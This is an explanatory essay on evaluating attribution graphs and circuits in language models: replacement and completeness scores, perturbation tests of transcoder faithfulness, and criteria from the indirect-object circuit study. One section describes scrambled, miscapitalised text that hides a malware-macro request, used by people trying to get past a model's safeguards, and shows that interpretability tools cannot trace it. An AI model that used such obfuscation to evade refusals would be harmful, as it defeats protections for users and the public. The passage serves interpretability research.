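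Cancellation can also make a graph look worse than it is. If features contribute +4 to a target feature and two error nodes contribute +3 and −3, the error share is 60%, although the errors have no net effect on the target.

Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. This would raise the error share in the first example to 1/6, or 17%, still far from half. It would also remove any negative error from the score. For example, a feature with inputs of +5 and −2 from other features and −1 from an error node would have an error share of zero under this rule, compared with 12.5% using absolute values.

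Keeping the signs would avoid these problems but create others. Shares of a signed sum can be negative or greater than 1, and they become very large when the net input is close to zero. The sum over paths would also no longer split the influence on the logit into fractions. Absolute values keep the scores between 0 and 1, but the scores then measure how much of a node's total absolute input comes from errors, not how much the errors change its activation.

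### Later values, and why they are hard to compare

Two papers from 2026 report higher completeness scores than the original work. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training CLTs and building graphs from them. *Cross-Layer TopK* uses the 36-layer language model Qwen3-8B-Base to compare four ways of deciding which CLT features are active.

| Source | Model and transcoder | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
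|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT | Example graph | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, PLTs | Example graph | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | Not stated | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* | Qwen3-8B-Base, best of four CLTs | 100 filtered passages | 0.617 | 0.902 |

This table is not a reliable ranking, because Draye and colleagues give one rounded figure for two different models and don't describe the prompts behind it. They show only one graph with a score, a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', which has a replacement score of 0.77. A prompt like that is probably easier to reconstruct than a random passage of text.

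*Cross-Layer TopK* filtered its prompts much as Ameisen and colleagues did. The model had to predict the right token, but with a probability below about 82% (a cross-entropy above 0.2). The token also had to be uncommon in the training text and absent from the rest of the prompt. These conditions remove easy predictions, which probably lowers the scores.

Depth also affects the replacement score. The best CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base and the CLT on the 18-layer model have nearly the same replacement score (0.617 and 0.61), but their completeness scores are 0.902 and 0.80. The relation between the scores implies an average backward walk of about 3.9 steps for Qwen and 2.0 for the 18-layer model. The Qwen figure is approximate because the published scores are averages over 100 prompts. The Qwen graphs seem to have smaller error shares at each step but about twice as many steps, and these differences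 cancel in the replacement score.

Reconstruction error doesn't predict the ordering across models either. The Qwen CLT has an FVU of 27%, and the CLT for the 18-layer model has a normalised error of about 11.5%, yet the Qwen graphs have higher completeness scores.

Some of the differences may come from the choice of outputs to explain. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes from the single most likely token. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source implementation of the graph method that by default uses the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Including less likely tokens can change a graph's score on the same prompt.

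Computing limits can also affect the scores. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute incoming edges only for the most influential nodes, and they count unexplored nodes as errors while choosing which to explore next. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a version of the same library, lists a default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes.

The completeness formula averages only over nodes that have inputs. A program that mistakenly included the tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs, would count them as fully explained. On the three-link chain, this would raise the completeness score from 0.80 to 0.86 with no change in the graph. Papers that report these scores should therefore say which nodes the average covers.

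Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems. *Cross-Layer TopK* scored its four CLTs on the same 100 prompts:

| Method | Active features per token (L0) | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

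The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods activate 360 features per token. One activates the same number in every layer, while the other lets the layers compete for them. Competition raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, and improved FVU by about half a percentage point. The larger change in the replacement score is what one would expect if small improvements at every step accumulate along each path.

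The paper attributes JumpReLU's second place, despite its high FVU, to its larger number of active features, which give influence more routes through features. Cancellation among the extra features might also contribute, since it lowers the error share without improving the reconstruction. Either way, a replacement score should be reported with L0, just as a reconstruction error should. A graph made from all of the model's own neurons would score 1 on both measures because it would have no error nodes, but it would be too large for most people to read.

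This also makes the replacement score a risky training target. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise it directly and got unstable, noisy results, so they still train on reconstruction error as a proxy. Ameisen and colleagues use both scores to compare methods during development and to find prompts on which their graphs are poor, not as goals in themselves.

### Pruned graphs and labelled subgraphs

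To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by logit influence and keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. When they score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as error nodes.

For the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", keeping 95% of node influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, so removing about three quarters of the nodes lowered the score by only 0.17. But the lower score reflects both reconstruction errors and features that the researchers chose to leave out, and a larger graph can recover only the influence of those features.

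Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, apply the scores to an even smaller set of features. Their program groups features that respond to the same concept, such as "Texas" or "capital", and counts only grouped features as explained. For Gemma-2-2B and the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups, which gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public graph that a person had annotated for the same prompt had 21 features in five groups and scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

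The human's graph explains much less by these numbers. Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the groups could control the model's answer. They took prompts about cities in 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. The features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases, since no human annotations exist for the other states. Random features from the same layers never switched the answer to Austin.

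The 21 hand-picked features were nearly as good for changing the answer as the much larger automatic set. The low replacement score reflects everything the annotator left out, including features that matter for producing any sensible continuation but have little to do with which capital the model names. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams, which often omit necessary but "boring" parts of the graph.

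### What a low error share leaves unexplained

Both scores treat every feature as an explanation, even if its label is misleading or nobody knows what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues consider a major source of error to be the gap between their descriptions of features and what the features respond to, but the error nodes include none of this error.

An attribution graph leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity is what needs explaining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person requires knowing what kept these features off. A graph can have a high score and still omit that information.

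The largest omission is attention. Reconstruction errors are stored as constants and become nodes that lower both scores. Frozen attention patterns are also stored constants, but they become part of the edge weights, so they lower neither score, and the influence that passes through them counts as fully explained.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after another "Aunt". Language models complete it with "Sally" using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The important step is finding the right position to copy from, which happens in the attention pattern. The graph for Haiku has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to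 "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt".

The scores can't detect this omission. Induction occurs even in two-layer attention models with no MLPs. Without MLPs, a transcoder has nothing to reconstruct, so the graph has no error nodes and both scores are exactly 1. The graph would still show only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

The choice of prompts can also hide the problem in published averages. *Cross-Layer TopK* excludes every prompt in which the correct token has already appeared. This sensibly removes trivial copying, but it also removes the standard cases of induction.

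In a second example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for the answer "B" contains a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", a feature that promotes saying "B", and a direct path from the letter in the question. It doesn't show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features guide attention to the right option, but they describe much of this account as conjecture.

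Later work has begun to include attention. Hanna and colleagues cite 2025 research by Harish Kamath and others that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream so that graphs can account for attention patterns. Draye and colleagues still freeze the patterns and list attention attribution as an important next step. Adding it would require redefining the scores. An attention head compares information at the position it attends from with information at the position it attends to, and the result depends on their product. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect attributions for attention to go to pairs of features. The present scores divide up a sum of single inputs, so they don't measure how much of such a product is explained when a feature supplies one side and an error node supplies the other.

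### The malware request: when error nodes dominate

In the opposite case, error nodes hide the computation and the scores can reveal this. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled the letters and mixed up the capitalisation of several words in the request. The model refused. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal are active at the start of the model's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to whatever the model recognised in the text.

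They don't find this surprising, since the text looks very different from most of the CLT's training data. It is still a serious limitation, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text like this, and researchers would particularly like to know what the model understood in those cases.

A graph like this can still have a fairly high completeness score. For example, the logit might get all its input from a refusal feature, which gets all its input from a second feature, which gets all its input from an error node. Two of the three nodes with inputs are fully explained, so completeness is 0.67. With five error-free links before the error node, it would be 0.83. The replacement score is 0 in both cases because no path connects the prompt to the logit, so the replacement score is the relevant one when asking what in the prompt caused a refusal.

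## Perturbing both models and comparing how they respond

The replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a graph consists of features, but not whether those features interact in the original model as they do in the graph. To test that, researchers have to perturb both models and check whether the original model responds as the local replacement model does.

An appendix to *Circuit Tracing* contains three quantitative tests of this kind. In two of them, Ameisen and colleagues check whether a graph's influence scores predict the effects of ablating a feature in the original model. In the third, they perturb both models in the same way and compare the resulting activations layer by layer.

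### How to ablate a feature in a model that doesn't contain it

The original model has no transcoder features to switch off, so researchers calculate what a feature contributes to the MLP outputs and change those outputs by that amount. For a PLT feature, this means changing the output at one layer. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and subtracting its decoder vector at each layer as the model runs can remove too much.

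Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces its unit by copying the unit from layer 2. Subtracting the unit at layer 2 then also removes the unit at layer 3. Subtracting another unit at layer 3 lowers the output there by a total of 2, twice the feature's contribution. This double counting can become large over many layers.

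Constrained patching avoids the problem. The researchers choose a range of layers and use the undisturbed run to calculate in advance what each MLP output in the range would be with the feature changed. They fix the outputs at those values and let the model run normally from the end of the range. In the example, layer 3's output is its original value minus 1, regardless of what happened at layer 2. Attention patterns keep their values from the undisturbed run.

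The drawback is that no MLP inside the range can respond, so a range covering the whole model would test nothing. If feature A at layer 1 excites feature B at layer 3, and the range ends at layer 5, then B's activation changes but can't affect any MLP output up to layer 5. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through other features at layer 13 and above. As the range extends, the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range includes the features that pass the effect on.

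Iterative patching captures more of a feature's total effect because it lets effects spread within the range. After each change, the researchers recompute the later features, and at the end of the range they put the resulting residual stream back into the original model. However, inside the range the transcoder's features respond instead of the original MLPs, and repeated encoding and decoding adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for checking a graph because it is more precise.

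### Why direct edges nearly always pass

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ that reads the residual stream where the patched range ends. The researchers multiply the activation of $s$ by $m$. Every MLP output between the two features then differs from its original value only by the change in what $s$ writes, and the frozen attention heads pass that change on linearly. Apart from any shift in the normalisation denominator, the target's preactivation changes by

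$$\Delta h_t = (m-1)\,a_s\,w_{s \to t} = (m-1)\,A_{s \to t}.$$

The last term is the edge weight from the graph multiplied by a known number. If the edge is 1.2, ablating the source ($m = 0$) lowers the target's preactivation by 1.2, and reversing the source's sign ($m = -1$) lowers it by 2.4. This happens no matter how badly the transcoder imitates the MLPs, because no MLP has responded to the change yet. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct interactions.

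If a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token, then inhibiting A will lower B almost automatically. The effects on C and the token depend on the original model's computation, so only effects two or more steps from A really test the graph.

An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=" includes both kinds of effect. In one path of the graph, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed "lookup" features for that pair of digits, which feed features for sums ending in 5 and then in 95. A parallel path estimates the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the lookup features weakened, which the direct edges made almost inevitable. The features for the sum also weakened, while the parallel path stayed mostly intact, and these two results are better evidence for the graph.

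The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which looks like the result of adding 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly indicated which features would weaken, but this simple reading of it didn't reliably predict the new answer.

### Does influence predict the effect of an ablation?

Researchers prune a graph by keeping the nodes with high logit influence, so those nodes ought to matter in the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, using constrained patching over several ranges of layers. For each ablation they measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the feature.

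The feature's logit influence, which counts indirect paths as well as its direct edge to the logit, predicted this divergence best. The direct edge alone was the next best predictor, followed by the feature's activation.

The comparison uses the correlation between the logarithm of each predictor and the logarithm of the KL divergence. Logarithms suit this measurement because KL divergence doesn't grow in proportion to the change in the logits. If an ablation changes the logit of each token $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, then

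$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_P(\delta),$$

where the variance weights each token by its original probability. Doubling the changes quadruples the divergence. On logarithmic scales this relationship is a straight line, which counts as a perfect correlation. Without logarithms, the few features with the largest effects would dominate the result.

The useful finding is that influence does better than direct edges. The main difference between them is that influence includes indirect paths, so those paths evidently contain some information about the original model. But direct edges are a weak baseline for early features, because most of those features' effects pass through later features. The ranking also doesn't show that any particular path is correct.

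The researchers also tested pairs of features. Again on 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in the graph and recorded how much each downstream feature's activation changed, as a fraction of its original value. They ignored the sign of the change because influence has no sign. The Spearman correlation between this change and the source feature's influence on the target was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if pairs with more influence always showed larger changes. In scatter plots for three example prompts, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

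The 0.72 correlation is probably a poor guide to distant effects. The patched range covered the source feature's layer and the next two, so for targets in the three layers after the source, the ablation measures only the source's direct effect. The original MLPs had no part in that effect, so these pairs can't provide much evidence about the original model's mechanism. Separate correlations for near and distant pairs would be more informative.

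On the other hand, even a perfect graph wouldn't score 1. In the earlier example of cancellation, a feature receives +5 and −4 from two other features and +1 from an error node, so its activation is 2. Removing the +5 switches the feature off, a change of 100%. Removing the −4 raises its activation to 6, a change of 200%. The graph describes the inputs exactly, but influence ranks the two sources in the wrong order, giving the +5 a share of 50% and the −4 a share of 40%.

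### Disturbing both models

The correlations concern individual nodes and pairs. To test the local replacement model as a whole, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both it and the original model at a single token position and compared the changes at every later layer. The replacement's attention patterns are frozen, so the researchers froze the original's too.

This comparison detects something that reconstruction error doesn't. Consider the first MLP after the disturbance, with a per-layer transcoder for simplicity and normalisation left aside. Its input was $x$ and is now $x + \delta$. The original produces $\text{MLP}(x+\delta)$. The local replacement model produces $TC(x+\delta) + e(x)$, because it still adds the error stored for the undisturbed input. The gap between them is

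$$\text{MLP}(x+\delta) - TC(x+\delta) - e(x) = e(x+\delta) - e(x).$$

The result of this test depends on how much the transcoder's error changes when the input is perturbed, not on how large the error is. Suppose an MLP doubles a single number. A transcoder that computes $2x - 1$ has an error of 1 for every input, so with that error added back, it responds to any perturbation exactly as the MLP does. Another transcoder always outputs 6. It has no error at an input of 3, but if the input rises to 4, the MLP gives 8 and the transcoder still gives 6. For very small perturbations, the test amounts to comparing the Jacobians of the two functions.

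The researchers used three kinds of perturbation. They added a feature's encoder vector (the direction it reads) to the residual stream, added a random direction, or perturbed a feature further upstream. They consider the upstream perturbation the most realistic. The model may show little activity along a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder vectors, so comparisons based on either could be unrepresentative.

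At each later layer $\ell$, they subtracted the activations of the undisturbed run from those of the disturbed run, separately for each model:

$$\Delta_{\text{orig}}^{\ell} = \tilde{x}_{\text{orig}}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{rep}}^{\ell} = \tilde{x}_{\text{rep}}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}.$$

The same $x^{\ell}$ appears in both because the undisturbed models match by construction. Comparing the disturbed activations directly would be misleading because a small disturbance leaves most of each vector unchanged, so the vectors would look similar even if the response were wrong.

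### Direction and size

Cosine similarity measures whether the two changes point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. Squared error also depends on their lengths. To put it on a common scale, one can divide it by the squared length of the original model's change:

$$E = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{rep}} - \Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}.$$

Suppose the original model's change is (3, 4), which has length 5. Some possible changes in the replacement model would score as follows:

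| Change in replacement model | Cosine similarity | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (6, 8) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| (0, 0) | Undefined | 1.00 |

The change of (6, 8) is in exactly the right direction but twice as long as it should be. Its cosine similarity is therefore perfect, but its error is as large as that of a model that doesn't respond at all. The error alone can't distinguish these two cases, or clearly separate either from (5, 0), which has the right length but the wrong direction.

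If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's, the two measures are related by

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

Ameisen and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4 one layer after the perturbation. If they normalised the error as above, these figures fit a response of the correct length that points about 37 degrees away from the original model's response ($1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$). A response only 60% as long would fit equally well. These are rounded averages, so the calculation is only a rough check. An error of 0.4 is still substantial, because the mismatch is about 63% ($\sqrt{0.4}$) as long as the original model's response. The appendix gives a cosine similarity of 60–80% one layer on for the 18-layer model's largest CLT, so 0.8 is at the top of that range.

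Part of the agreement may also come from the perturbation itself. If researchers measure activations in the residual stream, any vector they add remains there in both models. Suppose they add (3, 0) and the original model's next layer responds with (0, 4), for a total change of (3, 4). A replacement model that didn't respond would still show a change of (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original's change. Researchers could see how much of the score comes from the features' responses by comparing it with the score when all features are held at their activations from before the perturbation.

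### Further from the disturbance

The discrepancies compound over later layers. Agreement in direction declines gradually, but the paper calls the effect of compounding errors on the size of the response "catastrophically detrimental". For example, a response with a cosine similarity of 0.8 that is three times too long has an error $E$ of 5.2, compared with 1 for no response at all.

Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at matching the direction of the original model's response, and also worse at matching its size. Someone choosing a CLT by reconstruction error, output agreement or graph scores would pick the largest one, although it is somewhat less faithful by this test.

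PLTs had broadly the same cosine similarities as CLTs. The PLTs' normalised error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but with the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from their shorter paths. Because normalised error depends on the strength of the disturbance, they scaled the disturbances in this comparison so that each changed layer 6 by the same proportion of its size.

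The CLT is therefore not clearly ahead in mechanistic faithfulness, although it leads in replacement score. Most of that lead seems to come from its shorter paths. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), a study of image-recognition transformers, also found little difference between the two types. Both did worse when the replacement covered all layers and tokens. However, the study measured the models' outputs, not their responses to perturbations.

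### Why agreement fades with distance

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from the frozen normalisation denominators. When a disturbance enlarges the residual stream, the original model divides by the new size, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one. If a disturbance of length 10 is at right angles to a stream of length 10, the new length is about 14.1, so the replacement model's next layer receives an input about 1.41 times too large. That layer may then write too much to the stream, and the excess can build up. Rescaling affects every entry of the vector equally, which would explain why the size of the response is less accurate than its direction.

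Frozen normalisation denominators can't fully explain the error, because they are the same for dictionaries of every size on a given prompt, yet larger dictionaries do worse. Freezing the denominators in the original model too would show how much of the error comes from freezing them. In *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post about a toy transcoder with no original network, features crossing their thresholds caused much more error than frozen normalisation did, but this may not hold for trained models.

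In the original model, components that were inactive on the prompt can also become active after an ablation and reduce its effect. An attribution graph contains only the features active on the prompt, so it doesn't predict this response. The local replacement model can activate new features when perturbed, but it will reproduce the response only if the transcoder has learned the features involved.

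Interventions in the case studies usually had the effects that the researchers expected, despite the weak long-range results, but the case studies are a much less demanding test. Researchers usually change a group of related features at once and check whether other groups go up or down. They also try the intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the single feature for saying "A" in the second position barely changed the output, and the intervention had to be five times as strong to produce an effect. The case studies can therefore succeed even when the predicted size of each effect is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

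A sceptic can explain the decay more simply by saying that the replacement model uses a different mechanism, and that the difference shows once a disturbance has passed through enough steps. Ameisen and colleagues raise the possibility that a CLT takes a shortcut, replacing a nonlinear computation with a linear approximation that is often correct but could fail under a disturbance. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful* argues that the sparsity penalty rewards CLTs for leaving out middle-layer features. If the original model uses a middle step that the CLT skips, disturbing that step should change later layers in the original but not in the replacement. Researchers can check this directly when they know the intermediate variable, as in a small logic circuit.

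*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to CLTs because matching outputs don't show that two mechanisms are the same, as Olah's sorting example also illustrates. The objection applies less to perturbation tests, which compare internal activations and can expose differences that ordinary inputs don't. Still, two different mechanisms could respond alike to every perturbation researchers try.

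PLT features can't skip layers, yet PLTs show broadly similar agreement, which counts against skipped layers as the main cause of the decay. Both types of replacement model have imperfect reconstructions, stored errors that stay constant when they should change, and frozen denominators, and these could produce much of the decay without skipped layers. But PLTs can also compute the wrong function within a layer. The tests therefore don't rule out the sceptical reading, and they give little reason to trust a graph's predictions about the size of effects many layers away.

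### Open models

These tests used Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way. Published replications on open models are hard to find as of October 2026, and there may be none. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applies the tracing method to a single mechanism, so it can't replace averages over many prompts and layers.

The nearest evidence comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tested interventions on poetry planning with open models and open CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for possible rhyming words before it starts a line, and that changing those features changes the line. The 2026 paper measured the factor by which an intervention raised the probability of the word it was meant to promote. With the same procedure, the largest factor ranged from 3.8 to about 10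 million, depending on the CLT.

The ordering depended on the transcoder, not the language model. The intervention raised the word's probability to between 0.48 and 0.85 with one family of CLTs, but with another the probability never exceeded 0.000005. A researcher who tested only one combination could have concluded that the effect was dramatic or marginal, depending on which one they chose.

Ratios can also make weak effects look strong. One CLT increased the word's probability by a factor of 33,860, but only to 0.009, because the starting probability was less than one in a million. *Planning or Improvisation?* recommends reporting the starting probability, the final probability and what the model actually writes.

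This variation is a problem for comparisons between models that use different transcoders. Mao and colleagues used low-L0 transcoders for the smallest and largest of their four Qwen-3 models and standard ones for the two in between. They relied on output agreement to check that the transcoders weren't causing the differences between model sizes. But output agreement doesn't measure how strongly features respond to an intervention, and the open CLTs differed greatly in that response.

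## The indirect-object circuit: sufficiency, minimality and completeness

Before transcoders existed, researchers looked for circuits among a model's own attention heads and MLPs and tested them by ablation. They had no replacement model to check, but they still had to show that they had found the parts responsible for a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three criteria for this.

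### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. $F$ is the average logit difference over many such sentences. The full model $M$ has $F(M) = 3.56$, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

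$F$ compares only two tokens. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and $F$ does not measure how the model spreads the rest over other words.

The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. On the main route, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer later heads away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition, and negative name mover heads lower the correct name's logit. Eight backup name mover heads take over when the main ones are missing.

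The researchers left all the MLPs in place, so the circuit covers only the attention heads. Ablating every MLP after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name then has the higher logit. Attribution graphs instead miss part of what the attention heads do, because they freeze attention patterns. The S-inhibition heads work by changing those patterns, so a graph for this sentence would probably not show why the model didn't copy "John".

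### The three criteria

To run a circuit $C$ by itself, the researchers ablate every head outside it and measure the logit difference that remains, $F(C)$. The first criterion is sufficiency, which Wang and colleagues call "faithfulness". It requires

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. For the 26-head circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's performance.

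"Interpretability in the Wild" compares this circuit with a naive circuit of 13 heads, which has no backup or negative name movers and only some of the heads that detect repetition. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's. This may be partly because it lacks the negative heads, which lower the logit difference. Sufficiency alone would favour the naive circuit, even though it leaves out heads that the full model uses.

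The second criterion, ablation completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. It requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ ablated". The circuit and the full model should lose the same amount when the same heads are removed from both. This is not the graph completeness score.

Let $K$ be the three name mover heads. Ablating them lowered the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The naive circuit has no backup heads, so its logit difference falls far more and it fails the test. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

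A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers therefore tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to maximize the score. The first two methods gave only small scores for the 26-head circuit, but the third found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mix heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing. The 26-head circuit is therefore sufficient but not complete, and on the hardest subsets it did about as badly as the naive circuit.

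The third criterion, minimality, asks whether every head $v$ in the circuit makes a difference in some context. For each $v$ there should be a set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. $K$ can be empty, but a redundant head may show its effect only after its substitutes are gone. With the other two duplicate token heads removed, for example, ablating the third lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change equal to 37% of the full model's score. Every head in the circuit reached at least 1%. That is a lenient standard: one backup head changes the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only once all the main and negative name movers are gone.

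### When either of two components is enough

The effect of redundancy is easiest to see in a model with two components, A and B. The table gives the model's performance $F$ for three ways of combining them.

| Components left in place | OR: either is enough | AND: both are needed | ADDER: each contributes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
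| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the OR case, a circuit containing only A is sufficient, since $|1 - 1| = 0$. Testing completeness with $K = \{A\}$ leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0, while the full model still has B and scores 1. The difference is 1, the largest possible, so the circuit is incomplete.

A common test of necessity is to ablate one component of the full model at a time and see whether performance drops. In the OR case, ablating A or B alone changes nothing, so neither component would count as necessary, even though the model fails when both are ablated. Both components meet the minimality criterion, because in the circuit {A, B}, with B already removed, ablating A lowers the score from 1 to 0.

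*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) uses these three kinds of gate to explain what circuit discovery methods miss. Most methods use noising, which means running the model on a normal input and replacing some activations with ones from a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with other names. In the table, this corresponds to starting from the top row and removing one component. Performance changes by 0 for OR, 1 for AND and 0.5 for ADDER, so noising finds AND and ADDER gates but misses the redundant components of OR gates.

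Denoising starts from the bottom row. The model runs on the corrupted input, and the researcher restores one normal activation at a time. The output now changes by 1 for OR, 0 for AND and 0.5 for ADDER, so denoising finds OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising, and classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because a stricter search can miss some ADDER connections that the other finds, and these are then misclassified as AND or OR.

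The circuit found also depends on the search procedure. Suppose a greedy search uses noising on an OR gate with inputs A and B. Removing A changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. Removing B as well makes performance collapse, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. A method that estimates each component's effect separately from gradients finds neither.

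Chen and colleagues measure completeness differently, by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. This tests whether the circuit as a group is necessary. For an AND gate, a circuit with only A passes because the model fails without A. But that circuit can't do the task by itself, so it would fail the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, which includes sufficiency as the case where $K$ is empty.

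Sometimes a backup head B is inactive while head A works and becomes active only when A fails, so the two don't behave like a simple OR gate. Denoising would miss B because it restores B's activation from a normal run, in which B was inactive. To find B, a researcher has to remove A first and rerun the model, which is how Wang and colleagues came across the backup name movers.

Components that do nothing useful can also pass the criteria. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a model in which node A solves the task alone while two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing just one of these two spoils the output, so every node passes the minimality test, although removing both would leave a smaller circuit that works equally well. If a researcher treats the pair as one node, it correctly fails the test, so the result depends on how finely the researcher divides the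 model. A circuit containing A and the +1 node but not the −1 node is incomplete, and deleting the +1 node makes it complete, even though the completeness criterion is supposed to detect missing parts.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The example of Niels and Iván assumes that ablating a node sets its output to zero. If ablation instead replaced the output with its average, the constant nodes would keep their values, and the test would show that they don't matter.

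Suppose a head outputs 10 plus a signal of +1 or −1 that depends on which name is repeated, and on the current prompt it outputs 11. The main kinds of ablation would replace the 11 as follows:

- Zero ablation gives 0. It removes both the signal and the constant 10, which later parts of the model may rely on.
- Mean ablation gives the average over a set of prompts, here 10. The signal is gone and the constant remains.
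- Resample ablation gives the head's output on a different prompt, either 9 or 11. The constant remains, but the signal now comes from the other prompt and may be false.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation. They took the averages over sentences with three different names, so no name is repeated. Every ordinary task sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information and left part of the task's solution in the heads they meant to remove.

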